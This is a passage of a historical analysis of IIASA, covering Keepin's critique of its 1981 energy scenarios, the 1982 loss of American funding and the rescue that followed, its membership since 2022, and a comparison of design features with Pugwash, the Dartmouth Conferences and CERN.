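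The study divided the world into seven regions and described two scenarios up to 2030. The energy delivered to users grew to about two and a half times its 1975 level in the low scenario and about four times in the high one. One computer model estimated demand. A second, MESSAGE, found the cheapest way to meet it within limits on mining, imports and construction. A third estimated the effects on the rest of the economy. The published diagram showed results passing around a loop of models until they were consistent.

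Bill Keepin came to Laxenburg in 1981 to study these models and gave up his planned work when he saw how they behaved. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he reported that he could reproduce the main energy supply results with a hand calculator, using only the team's input numbers.

Keepin's first example was oil for a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia. The team had entered three grades of oil, at about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel, and had capped how much the region could extract each year and how much it could import. Keepin assumed that the region would extract and import as much as the caps allowed, using up the cheapest grade first. The curves he drew on that assumption matched the published results almost exactly. He found much the same for gas, coal and uranium.

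IIASA's energy study set ceilings on how much energy each region could take from the cheapest sources. The ceilings were nearly always lower than the region's needs, so the forecasts mostly repeated them. Those results could be worked out without a computer, and they depended on the people who set the ceilings.

Keepin also objected that small changes in the inputs caused large changes in the results. The scenarios gave a big role to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Keepin traced this to a cost advantage of 2 per cent, starting some 25 years in the future. Nobody can estimate costs that precisely so far ahead. Yet Häfele's team had presented its conclusions as robust, including one that implied building a nuclear power station every few days for fifty years. Keepin concluded that the supply projections were opinion and that policymakers should not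 rely on them.

Keepin limited his criticism to the scenarios. Many of the 140 scientists had no part in them, and some strongly disagreed with the methods. He praised the team for gathering consistent data from every region of the world, and thought the working relationships formed at IIASA were perhaps its most important contribution. But the scenarios were the most prominent part of the study, and filled 300 of the main report's 850 pages.

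A year later, Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that he had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep a great many assumptions consistent with one another, not to predict the future. They said that specialists on coal, uranium and other resources had spent years working out the ceilings, and that it was easy to reproduce the answer once somebody else had found the inputs. They accepted that this kind of model switches from one option to another on the slightest cost advantage, but said they had always known this.

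Häfele and Rogner found a mistake in Keepin's analysis. He had reported that nuclear power would disappear from North America by 2030 in the low scenario if it cost 16 per cent more and the region could mine 7 per cent more coal. But the 7 per cent was the increase in the total over fifty years, and he had raised the annual ceiling so that by 2030 it was almost 40 per cent higher. When they reran the model with an increase of 7 per cent, nuclear power did not disappear.

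Their corrected figures still support Keepin's main point, though. In the rerun, a modest change in costs and coal supplies cut North American nuclear output in 2030 from 491 gigawatts to 160, and output from breeders from 301 to 37. It's hard to call a projection robust if it depends so much on a cost fifty years away.

The argument that the scenarios were not predictions is also open to question. Leo Schrattenholzer, a former team member, recalled that the team thought there was roughly an even chance that actual world energy demand would fall between the high and low scenarios, which is a loose forecast.

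Keepin published a revised critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), in the journal *Policy Sciences*, again arguing that the principal results had passed through the models unchanged. The same volume included an article by Brian Wynne on the study's institutional setting. Both critics concluded that the scenarios consisted largely of the assumptions of the modellers and their leader, and were therefore biased.

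Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, later compared the projections with actual energy use and newer forecasts. The low scenario had followed world energy use closely up to 1990, and its figures for later years were in line with what other forecasters then expected for most fuels. The high scenario was already out of date. The worst error was in nuclear power, where even the low scenario's figure for 2020 was at least three times the middle forecast of 1992.

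The study's success in projecting total demand has little bearing on Keepin's argument, because he took its demand estimates as given and tested only its account of supply. He had found the scenarios most fragile on nuclear power, and their nuclear projections turned out to be the least accurate.

IIASA published both Keepin's critique of its flagship project and the reply as working papers. Keepin could test the models so thoroughly because the energy group had released a 570-page volume documenting them in 1982. An earlier critic, writing in 1981, did not have those details. The institute's openness helped to expose the problem, but only after the conclusions had appeared in *Science* and *Scientific American*.

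### Smaller collaborations

Some of IIASA's most admired work came from small teams. The ecologist C. S. Holling led a project on the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that periodically strips the needles from forests in eastern and central North America. In a model he published with Donald Ludwig and Dixon Jones in 1978, birds keep the caterpillars in check while the trees are young. As the forest matures, it gives the caterpillars more food and shelter, until the birds can no longer control them and their numbers surge. The outbreak kills many of the older trees, and the cycle begins again.

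The model showed why gradual growth can lead to a sudden disaster, and why spraying insecticide may only postpone one, since spraying preserves the mature forest that feeds the next outbreak. Holling's group developed a wider approach called adaptive management, which treats each policy as an experiment to learn from and correct. Holling told McDonald that Howard Raiffa had brought together the right mixture of disciplines, and that it helped that he, the mathematician George Dantzig and others had brought some of their best students and younger colleagues. The forest and most of the people McDonald named were North American, so the project is better evidence of good science at IIASA than of East–West cooperation.

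The collaboration between James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin did cross the East–West divide. They studied how population statistics can hide differences between individuals. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people are frail, with a 20 per cent chance of dying each year, and half are robust, with a 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 12.5 per cent of the group die. Ten years later, most of the survivors are robust, and the yearly death rate has fallen to about 7 per cent. The group seems to be getting healthier, although no individual's risk has changed. A demographer who missed this could draw the wrong conclusion about ageing or medical care.

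Vaupel and Yashin kept working together after they left IIASA. Many other professional contacts began there, along with friendships and several marriages. McDonald gives few other examples in detail, so it's hard to tell how typical they were. They wrote at least thirteen papers together, which is probably well above average.

IIASA also gave Soviet scholars a place to discuss ideas that were risky at home. In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff argued that capitalist economies rise and fall in waves lasting about half a century. The theory was awkward for Communists because it suggested that capitalism would recover from its crises, and Stalin condemned Kondratieff's ideas in the 1930s. According to McDonald, Soviet scholars first discussed them publicly at an IIASA conference in 1983, two years before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

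The Young Scientists Summer Program, which Roger Levien started in 1977, brought people to Laxenburg early in their careers. It had ten participants in its first year and more than fifty by the late 1990s. Member organisations, outside reviewers and former participants praised it, and it helped the institute find future staff. It was IIASA's only substantial training success in its first decade. The Eastern Europeans had wanted much more training, and Raiffa later listed his neglect of it among the things he would do differently.

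### What outside reviewers thought

The National Science Foundation, which paid the American dues, commissioned outside reviews of IIASA in 1976 and 1979. Experts visited Laxenburg, specialists assessed the institute's publications, and the reviewers surveyed Americans who had worked there or attended its conferences. Several more assessments followed in 1980, including one titled "IIASA From Youthful to 'Useful'". From 1985 the foundation also had specialists review every proposal for an American contribution. In 1993 the Council set up three external committees, each responsible for a third of the research, and one visited each year.

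By McDonald's account, every review found projects to praise and others to strengthen or close, and all led to further support. He was an insider summarising them in a sentence or two, so the originals may be more critical. Carl Kaysen, who wrote one of the 1980 reports, was not a complete outsider either, as he had gone to Moscow with McGeorge Bundy in 1967 to discuss creating the institute. Still, the reviews make it harder to believe that the research was poor overall, as American officials claimed when they cut off funding in the early 1980s.

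The 1970s reviews came too early to assess *Energy in a Finite World*. A visiting committee might have missed the problem anyway, because Keepin found it by going through the input data line by line.

IIASA says its water pollution study from the 1980s is still the basis of water policy design in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union, but it cites no law or regulation that draws on the study. McDonald's claims are better supported. He credits the institute with setting the standard in the mid-1980s for estimating how global warming would affect world agriculture, and with starting networks that later contributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

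### Did it change how governments think?

McDonald considers IIASA a success because scientists from both blocs did good work together for years with little government interference. But he found little evidence that the understanding that individuals gained there systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Some Westerners who saw the Soviet system up close decided it was even worse than they had thought. Solly Zuckerman wrote in 1988 that IIASA had "little to boast about" in promoting East–West understanding.

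McDonald was writing about what people learned from one another, so RAINS is not really a counterexample. Negotiators got numbers from RAINS through an international commission, and a government could use it without personally trusting anyone in Laxenburg.

People at IIASA had a closer link to national policy in economics. In 1989 Stanislav Shatalin, one of Gorbachev's main economic advisers, encouraged the institute to bring Eastern and Western economists and officials together to discuss Soviet reform. Gorbachev made little use of the results. Boris Yeltsin made more, and in November 1991 he appointed Petr Aven, who had worked on the IIASA project, as Russia's minister of foreign economic relations. Aven is only one example, and his appointment came just weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

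The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė argues that IIASA's influence was slower and deeper. She describes the institute as a "rare zone of freedom" where leading Soviet scientists could try out ideas, read Western literature and make contacts. With Western colleagues, they built computer simulations of the world's long-term future, including the effects of climate change and nuclear winter. She thinks this work undermined the belief, central to Soviet government, that planners could set a goal and steer society straight to it.

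Part of Rindzeviciute's evidence comes from the writings of Soviet decision scientists, who studied how organisations make choices. They drew on systems analysis to describe government as continuously adapting to changing conditions rather than carrying out a plan. She notes that they could describe society in more complex terms than Soviet sociologists, whom Marxist-Leninist doctrine constrained. Mathematics gave the decision scientists some protection, because a paper about feedback and uncertainty did not look like an attack on the Party.

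Soviet scientists also used systems analysis to criticise particular government policies, especially large infrastructure projects imposed from above. Rindzeviciute finds this criticism most prominent in their work on such projects in poorer countries. She interprets it as a new standard of good government and a resource for liberalising the Soviet regime from within. Her *Soviet Policy Sciences and Earth System Governmentality* extends the argument to Soviet debates about whether anyone could govern systems on a planetary scale.

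Her evidence is good on what these experts thought, but weaker on how much of their thinking was due to IIASA. The Soviet Union had its own specialists in operations research and cybernetics, who could read at least some Western work without going to Austria. Scientists who already doubted central planning may also have been more eager than most to go to Laxenburg. The institute gave such people colleagues, computers and an official reason to pursue the subject, which probably sped up the change in their thinking without being its only cause.

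McDonald worked mainly from American documents and was looking for effects on policy, so he would have had trouble detecting such a change, and the two accounts are compatible. Rindzevičiūtė's is probably the better guide to what happened among Soviet experts, but McDonald's is a useful warning against assuming that their new ideas altered decisions. The Soviet leaders who supported IIASA had hoped its methods would make planning work better, but those methods gave some of their own specialists reasons to doubt that it could. By the time such doubts were common in Moscow, the economy was failing and Gorbachev was allowing open criticism, either of which could have produced them without IIASA's influence.

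## How did IIASA survive spying charges and the loss of American government support?

In 1982 IIASA lost its American government funding, and the Soviet leadership decided to pull out too. Some of the institute's most influential work, including the acid rain model, came after that. Most of the detail about the crisis comes from McDonald, who had the files of Charles Maechling, who helped organise the rescue. His account is therefore fuller on the rescuers than on the officials who wanted the United States to leave.

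### The Belozerov affair

In 1981 the last issue of *Now!*, a British news weekly, accused Arkady Belozerov of spying connected with North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov, a Soviet citizen, was IIASA's Secretary and handled its external relations. He denied the charge but resigned immediately after talking to the director, Roger Levien, saying that even an allegation could damage the institute. He then returned to the Soviet Union.

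McDonald does not say whether the charge was true. The resignation is weak evidence either way, since even an innocent man who cared about IIASA would have had good reason to leave quickly. Because the alleged target was outside the institute, IIASA could not answer the charge by pointing out that it had no secrets.

### Washington withdraws

The Reagan administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 1982 halved funding for the international division of the National Science Foundation (NSF). With the support of the NSF's director, John Slaughter, the division then chose to stop funding IIASA. It said that other programmes mattered more, especially those with a single partner country, that the Soviets did not reciprocate, and that the research was poor.

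Spying was not on this list, so the Belozerov affair was probably not the main cause of the first cut, though it can't have helped. The complaint about reciprocity is harder to interpret, because the Soviet Union paid the same dues as the United States. Officials presumably meant that the Soviet Union learned more from IIASA than it shared.

Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, protested to Slaughter, to the budget director and to the secretary of state. Several Western European governments asked the administration to reconsider, and several hundred American scientists wrote to Slaughter and to members of Congress. Congress restored the money for 1982.

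The administration removed IIASA's funding again in its 1983 budget proposal and added national security to its reasons. In an April 1982 report, the House science committee rejected the three earlier arguments. It left the final judgement on security to the president, though it doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence. Members of Congress could judge the quality of IIASA's papers themselves, but they were reluctant to overrule the president on a threat he described from secret files.

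By then the White House had already decided to end its support. Frank Press, Handler's successor, had written in March that the Academy had reviewed classified documents and still thought it should remain a member. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied on 20 March that the government was withdrawing its support completely. He repeated the complaint about reciprocity, referred to "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and said other international programmes served American science better. He also thought it would be particularly inappropriate to stay in while the United States was taking other steps to show its displeasure over martial law in Poland, which the Communist government had imposed the previous December. He suggested that the Academy give notice soon.

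Nobody claimed that IIASA had anything to do with martial law in Poland, and the institute could do nothing about it, whereas it could have answered a security complaint by changing how it worked. The White House had come to treat American membership as one more thing it could take away from the Soviet bloc.

### A new American member

Keyworth could stop the funding, but only the National Academy of Sciences, which held the American seat, could give it up. The Academy agreed to leave at the end of 1982, and its council passed a resolution expressing hope that American scientists could continue to take part.

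A group of IIASA's American supporters had been preparing since December 1981. Maechling chaired it, and Chester Cooper of Oak Ridge Associated Universities ran it from day to day. Its members included Levien, Howard Raiffa and the staff director of a congressional science subcommittee. The group first tried to reverse the administration's decision, but after Keyworth's letter it looked for another American organisation to take the seat and private money to pay the dues. The administration and the National Academy both promised to stay neutral.

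Raiffa, who taught at Harvard, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society also based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its council voted over the summer to take on the membership. The two academies and IIASA's Council then passed matching resolutions. The transfer required no government's signature and took effect on 1 January 1983.

IIASA's Council also had to accept irregular payments and want the Americans to stay. It had said in November 1981 that it would be flexible, and it held an emergency session in April 1982 to reaffirm its support for the institute. Maechling and Cooper presented their plan to the Council in June. While in Vienna, Maechling also briefed the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had helped Pugwash a generation earlier.

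For 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, or 57 per cent of its dues of about $2 million, which left it nearly $900,000 short. Each year the Academy let IIASA bill it for the full dues but told the Council how much less it expected to raise.

Some of the money came from American corporations that Levien had brought in before the crisis. In 1979, with help from Jermen Gvishiani and the American T. Keith Glennan, he had started a programme through which the corporations paid for industrial research at IIASA. The programme ended after the withdrawal, but several of its donors kept giving. Large private foundations interested in the institute's subjects were also essential. According to McDonald, no other member has raised enough private money to get through a complete loss of government funding.

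### Britain leaves and the Soviet Union nearly does

The Royal Society, which represented Britain, withdrew in May 1982. It cited the American government's decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, but later took back the second reason. The Fellowship of Engineering offered to take the British seat if it could find the money, but it could not, and British membership lapsed.

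Britain and the United States each had a second organisation willing to take over the country's seat at IIASA from the first. IIASA's nongovernmental form allowed both replacements in principle, but only the Americans had rich foundations to pay for one. Britain eventually rejoined, and its government's research funding agency now holds the seat.

In Moscow, IIASA had become harder to defend after Aleksei Kosygin, its most powerful supporter, died in 1980. Officials asked why the Soviet Union should pay when the American government would not, and senior officials decided to leave. Gvishiani gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new boss, Guri Marchuk, who hesitated but agreed to help. Marchuk persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, that the Soviet Union should stay. Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982.

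McDonald cites no document for this story, and he interviewed Gvishiani and his assistant, so it may exaggerate Gvishiani's part. The story is also awkward for IIASA's defenders, because an American official who believed that Soviet intelligence was using the institute would not have been reassured that the head of the KGB helped to save it. But Andropov was also about to run the country, and he may simply have seen no reason to abandon a respected institute just after the Americans had withdrawn.

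The Soviet decision to stay probably mattered more to IIASA's finances than the loss of American government support. Raiffa remembered smaller members paying a sixth of what a superpower paid. On that scale, with 17 members, each superpower supplied about 22 per cent of the dues. Losing 43 per cent of the American share cost the institute roughly a tenth of its dues, and Britain's departure cost another 4 per cent. If the Soviet Union had also left, the total loss would have been more than a third, or over half if its five Eastern European allies had followed.

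### Grants that took more than a year

Early in 1984 the American Academy formally asked the government to resume supporting IIASA. That September the secretary of state, George Shultz, clarified that the government could fund individual projects if officials first checked each one against American policy on scientific cooperation and national security.

The American Academy then persuaded its supporters in Congress to include money for IIASA in the NSF's budget for 1986, and in October 1985 it submitted a proposal for six projects costing $500,000. The National Security Council rejected the proposal in March 1987. The NSF funded later proposals, providing $455,000 in fiscal year 1987, $550,000 in 1988 and $845,000 in 1989, though each took 14 or 15 months to get through scientific review and security clearance.

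Project grants were a poor substitute for dues because an institute that hires people on one- or two-year contracts cannot easily plan around money that may arrive in 15 months or not at all. The other members also noticed that the Americans were paying less than agreed and choosing what to pay for, and would have liked the same terms. In 1987, at the urging of Canadian senator Michael Kirby, the Council reset dues to match what members were actually paying. By then the Americans were paying about half of what they owed, and most of the Eastern Europeans had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion.

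The Soviet organisation kept paying its dues at the 1982 level, without the yearly increases for inflation. By 1986 those increases had added about 22 per cent to the bill, so it was paying a little over four-fifths of what it owed. Even so, it led the Council in being patient with the Americans. IIASA kept its American member through the 1980s partly because the Soviet Union, which had the most obvious grounds for complaint, chose not to insist on equal payment.

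### Why the White House came back

In May 1989 Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who chaired the American Academy's IIASA committee, asked the new secretary of state, James Baker, for a high-level review. The American Academy would leave IIASA if the government did not agree by the end of the year to pay full dues. The State Department replied in August that policy had not changed.

The committee turned to other parts of the government, and by the end of October the National Security Council was leading a review by several agencies. In late November officials concluded that no security reason remained for staying out. On 28 December President Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, telephoned Brooks to say that the president was determined to take part. The NSF recorded the decision in a later grant, writing that the president had found IIASA's scientific work useful and worth supporting.

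The fall of the Berlin Wall in autumn 1989 helped. McDonald quotes an official who said early in 1989 that "fifty folks" from the Defense Department used to turn up to argue against IIASA whenever it was on the agenda, but no longer did. IIASA had also reconfigured its international computer connections, and that year the American Academy sent two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories to inspect the institute. The American government clarified the export rules for its equipment. McDonald was told that some of these steps mattered but could not find out which.

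The Bush administration also saw a use for IIASA in climate research. In November 1989, more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to discuss climate change. The United States was one of the few that opposed explicit targets for cutting greenhouse gases, arguing that nobody knew enough about how to make the cuts or what they would cost. Bromley told Bush that no international body could supply good information on either question, and Bush told him to create something that could. Officials planned three regional centres for climate research and considered adapting IIASA to be the centre for Europe and Africa.

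The American government still refused to pay membership dues outright, but it would fund research on global environmental change and on economic reform in formerly planned economies. The Council therefore had to build a programme that both the Americans and the other members wanted. According to the NSF, the State Department still had to confirm in April 1990 that a grant for IIASA projects fitted American foreign policy. In May Brooks was confident enough to commit the American Academy to staying in IIASA. The Council adopted a new plan built on global change in June 1991.

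The members could have declared the institute's job done when the Cold War ended. Its American supporters had spent seven years asking foundations for money, and they also might reasonably have stopped in 1989 if Washington had refused again.

### What the classified record contains

The American government never published its evidence that the Soviet Union was misusing IIASA, and people who knew the record still disagreed about it when McDonald wrote in the late 1990s. Some said it plainly justified the withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment to the American intelligence services.

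The National Academy's verdict counts against the first view, because its leaders had read classified documents and wanted to stay. But the Academy had helped found the institute and would have been reluctant to see it as a Soviet asset. The November 1989 finding does not help much, since officials decided only that there was no longer a security reason to stay out. Nobody has publicly named a secret that the Soviets obtained through Laxenburg. They would more plausibly have gained contacts, access to Western computers, or a place to post an intelligence officer, and it is hard to say how serious that was without seeing the files.

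McDonald thought it unnecessary to settle the matter because policy depended on what officials believed at the time. That explains what happened, but anyone deciding whether to build a similar institute would want to know whether the officials were right.

### Relying on a few people and one government

IIASA's founders gave it many members partly so that it would not depend on one. This helped to an extent. McDonald doubts that a purely American and Soviet institute would have lasted seven years without White House support. But Washington's decision to withdraw support also gave the British a reason to leave, gave the Soviets an argument for leaving, and led Eastern European members to reduce their payments. French support declined too, and the Council ended France's membership in 1993, after the Americans had returned. Having 17 members helped less than it might have because so many of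 them were watching what the United States and the Soviet Union did.

The institute also had few supporters inside most of its members' governments. In the United States and the Soviet Union, it survived because a handful of founders, above all Raiffa and Gvishiani, were still around and knew whom to contact. McDonald advises future projects to build stronger support in each country and seek more money from industry and philanthropists.

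### IIASA since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries had member academies at IIASA. The Russian Academy of Sciences had inherited the Soviet seat, and the Ukrainian academy had belonged since 1994, by IIASA's account.

Other associations of academies split over the war. ALLEA, the European federation, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. In March 2022 the Ukrainian academy decided to leave the International Association of Academies of Sciences, which it had helped create, because the association would not condemn the invasion, according to Poltava Polytechnic's *NAS of Ukraine leaves the International Association of Academies of Sciences*.

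IIASA kept both academies as members. Its director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, signed a letter in *Nature* arguing against cutting scientific ties, according to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*. Later that year the institute published a statement on science diplomacy urging countries "not to withdraw from this informal diplomatic arena", as quoted in scilog, the Austrian Science Fund's magazine.

All three associations had academies as members, so the nongovernmental form does not by itself explain why IIASA held together. The Ukrainian academy was clearly willing to leave a body it found intolerable. It may have stayed in IIASA because the research was useful. Since the invasion, IIASA scientists and Ukrainian colleagues have studied the war's greenhouse gas emissions, its effect on forest fires and how to rebuild the country's agriculture.

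IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, including the academies of Russia and Ukraine and bodies from the United States, China, Iran and Israel. Russians were still one of the largest national groups on the staff. In late November 2026 IIASA still listed the Russian academy as a member, and its Ukrainian page still listed the Ukrainian academy.

It is less clear how much Russia's membership means in practice. The latest news item on the Russian page dates from November 2023, though papers on Russian forests and peat fires have continued to appear. The annual report does not list dues by country, so it does not show whether Russia is paying. Dmitry Shchepashchenko, an institute researcher who has published on Russian forests, co-wrote a 2024 paper with Ukrainian scientists on how the war raises the risk of forest fires. This is the kind of contact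 the founders wanted, but it is only one example.

Money has been a greater problem than the war between members. Income from dues fell 22 per cent, from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025. IIASA says Brazil's and Indonesia's memberships ended in 2024, which may explain part of the fall. Staff accepted temporary cost-saving measures. Contracts and grants rose by €4.5 million, which more than covered the loss, but this money is usually tied to particular projects. The institute rates disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its biggest risk.

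China has responded by offering more money. IIASA reports that its Chinese member organisation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, is doubling its dues from 2026, and that the current director general, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, met the foundation's president in Beijing in December 2025. The institute has been running deficits, so the increase is welcome. But one government will now pay a larger share of the dues, which is how the trouble began in 1982.

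The United States has stayed in IIASA, but its contribution looks modest. IIASA thanks it for a five-year grant, which is worth up to $4.2 million and ends in July 2030, according to a listing of the NSF award. If the listing is right and the United States contributes nothing else, that is at most $840,000 a year, less than the American Academy raised from private donors for 1983, even before adjusting for inflation.

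The American Academy held the American seat until 2003, when it went back to the National Academy of Sciences, according to IIASA. The National Academy was still the member at the end of 2025, but by November 2026 IIASA's *United States of America* page named the NSF instead. The reasons for the change are not public. At about that time, the NSF was reconsidering its funding for the National Academy's work with international scientific bodies, according to *Uncertain Future for U.S. Participation in International Scientific Disciplinary Unions* (2026) from FABBS, an American federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

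So far the new arrangement has spared IIASA an open break with Washington. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of a list of international bodies after a review of intergovernmental organisations, cited in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). IIASA may have been spared because it is not formally intergovernmental. In 1982 a private academy held the American seat. It read the evidence, told the White House that it disagreed and then helped to pass the membership on. The NSF would find each of those steps much harder because it is a federal agency whose budget and leadership depend on the president.

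## Which design features made these venues work?

Pugwash and IIASA had quite different designs. A feature that only one of them had cannot have been essential to every venue, though it may have been essential to that one. Little more can be concluded from two cases, so it helps to look at others.

The closest comparison is the Dartmouth Conferences, a series of private meetings between Americans and Soviets that began at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1960. President Eisenhower wanted respected private citizens to discuss the two countries' problems off the record. Their governments could then review the proposals and arrange official talks without losing face, according to *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding* (Graham, 1973). The magazine editor Norman Cousins took the idea to Moscow, where officials agreed only on the fifth or sixth attempt. The forty people who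 met in December 1972 included business executives, economists, writers and politicians as well as scientists.

European governments set up CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to pool money and expertise for research that none of them could afford alone, according to the British policy institute Chatham House. This makes it a good example of stable funding but a poor one of bringing enemies together. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, Italy, which the Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam founded in 1964, is a more distant comparison because it mainly aimed to keep scientists from poorer countries in touch with research elsewhere.

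| Feature | Pugwash | IIASA | Dartmouth | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host country | sometimes | yes, Austria | no, the two rivals took turns | yes, Switzerland |
| Nongovernmental form | yes | yes, but governments paid | yes | no, states are the members |
| People take part as individuals | in name, but Eastern governments chose theirs | staff yes, Council no | yes | staff yes, council no |
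| Balanced control with vetoes | balanced committee, no formal veto | yes, each bloc could block decisions | joint control, no votes | one vote per state, no blocs |
| Agenda off secret or urgent matters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Open results | partly | yes | no | yes |
| First-rate scientists | yes | mostly | some, among other professions | yes |
| Access to leaders | strong in Moscow, uneven in the West | strong at the founding, weaker later | strong | through member governments |
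| Several countries | yes | yes | no, two | yes |
| Secure money | no | until 1981 | foundation grants | yes |

### Did the neutral country matter most?

Several of these venues were founded or first planned outside neutral countries, so neutral ground alone doesn't seem to explain why they worked. Soviet and Chinese scientists came to the first Pugwash conference in Canada, a NATO member. IIASA's negotiators agreed orally in 1969 to put it in Britain, and France was still offering sites in 1972. The Trieste centre developed in Italy, another NATO country. The Dartmouth Conferences alternated between the United States and the Soviet Union.

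A conference can take turns like this, but an institute cannot move its library and staff every year, so it has more need of a host that everyone will keep accepting. Neutrality probably mattered more to IIASA after 1972 than during the negotiations. If the 1969 bargain had held and the institute had opened in Britain, IIASA would have lost its host country's member when the Royal Society withdrew in 1982, the same year it lost the American government's money. France, the other finalist, lost its membership in 1993. A British or French government might have tried harder to keep paying for an institute on its own soil, so these withdrawals don't show for certain what would have happened, but neutral Austria had less reason to follow Washington.

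Austria's neutrality is also hard to separate from its generosity, and a neutral country with less to spend might well have lost to France.

A neutral host also does not protect a venue from its own members' decisions. CERN is based in neutral Switzerland, but its council, whose voting members are European states and Israel, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. IIASA, in neutral Austria, kept its Russian member. The outcomes differed because the two venues had different members with different aims.

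### Getting founded

Moscow's permission was the only thing every East–West venue needed. Support from Western leaders was more optional. Pugwash started with little support from Washington or London, whereas the Dartmouth Conferences had the explicit support of both Eisenhower and Khrushchev, according to Stewart in *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations*. Stewart is an insider who attended 120 of the first 148 sessions, but his point about the two leaders fits Graham's earlier account.

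An expensive institute needed political backing and promising research, not just permission. McDonald thinks IIASA would never have started as a bridge between East and West without the promise of exciting research. He thinks exciting research alone probably would not have been enough either, although the documents support this less clearly. In his reading, political backing mattered most at the start of the negotiations, and the quality of the research plan mattered most at the end, when Western scientists had to decide whether to go.

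Both sides also had to feel that the venue belonged to them. In June 1966 a group of American officials under Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, suggested an East–West foundation or university to teach Eastern Europeans Western methods of farming and business administration, but nobody built it. By November the White House was considering an institute for problems that all advanced economies shared, and Johnson's adviser Francis Bator warned that settling the details in advance would offend both allies and Eastern Europeans. Stewart similarly thinks that joint ownership of the money, the agenda and the choice of participants was critical to the Dartmouth Conferences, and writes that neither side was doing something "for, to, or on the other".

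East and West owned IIASA equally, but McDonald argues that the institute was possible partly because they wanted different things from it. Westerners saw it as a window on the East, and Easterners saw it as a chance to live and travel in the West. He concludes that symmetry helps negotiators sell a deal at home, but that differences in what the sides want often make the deal possible.

One meeting in Moscow went badly after the Soviet hosts took control of the agenda, as the American scholar Daniel Pipes describes in the Middle East Forum's *My Disastrous Meeting with the Soviets*. The hosts had printed a programme that gave their own side more presentations. At the start of the first session, Yevgeny Primakov mumbled that the programme would stand unless anyone objected. The Americans were still fumbling with their translation headsets and missed their only chance to change it.

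Primakov also co-chaired the Dartmouth Conferences' working group on regional conflicts in the 1980s, a group that was still meeting years after he left. The two sides agreed on its agenda, and each meeting took up the argument where the last one had stopped. The contrast suggests that shared control matters, since Primakov was a leading figure in both cases. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the American delegations also differed and Pipes's account is hostile.

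### Staying alive

CERN has had the most secure funding of the four. According to Frazier (2024) in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, each state's dues depend on the programmes it joins and on its national income, averaged over three years. From the start, members agreed to automatic yearly increases. A state in financial trouble can pay late and keep its place, and some governments pay the dues from their foreign policy budgets, which are less likely to be cut deeply. Members don't insist that CERN spend their money in their own countries, whereas many of IIASA's funders wanted a return at home.

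However, CERN's rules would probably not have saved IIASA from its crisis. Frazier himself attributes much of CERN's stability to its founders, who were few, close to one another and similar in their aims. Nobody has tried CERN's formula on a member that wanted to punish another member. In 1982 the United States could easily afford its dues but was refusing to pay them.

Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences got by with much less secure money because they needed only enough for a few meetings a year, which foundations could pay for. The Kettering Foundation, an American nonprofit, took on the American side of the Dartmouth Conferences around 1970 and was still convening it in 2017, with a Russian fund as its counterpart, according to the Kennan Institute. A venue that small can survive a hostile president as long as he does not forbid people to attend.

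The number of countries mattered in a similar way. Having many members spread IIASA's costs, but the Dartmouth Conferences lasted for decades with only two countries. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, Saunders, a former American diplomat who co-chaired the regional conflicts group with Primakov, said that two-sided talks were probably the better way to understand the relationship between the superpowers. Even a wide membership leaves some countries out. McDonald reports that the United Nations industrial development agency in Vienna was wary of IIASA at first, perhaps because the agency's Algerian head distrusted an exclusive East–West club.

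Nongovernmental venues have been most useful when governments stop speaking. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended its participation in a joint commission that covered issues from civil society to nuclear security. Private citizens revived the Dartmouth Conferences the same year, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russian citizens' diplomacy, with a side of skeet-shooting* reports. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, however, the American and European governments halted all scientific cooperation between their government scientists and Russian ones, according to the Belfer Center's *Russia-U.S. Relations in 2025*.

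The effects of choosing safe subjects and publishing results are harder to judge separately, because the venues that did one also did the other. IIASA and CERN published their work and avoided weapons research. CERN's founding convention rules out any concern with military requirements. Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences discussed the most dangerous disputes in private. Both combinations seem to work. An institute that published findings on nuclear weapons would have given every member government a reason to interfere, and a private conference on water pollution would have served little purpose.

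Privacy also shaped how people talked. Saunders said the Dartmouth group did not let anyone read a paper, because at academic conferences people think about their own papers and don't listen. Each side introduced a subject in about ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five. Pugwash circulated papers, so the ban on reading them was not essential, but it suited a group that wanted to understand a disagreement more than to publish a finding.

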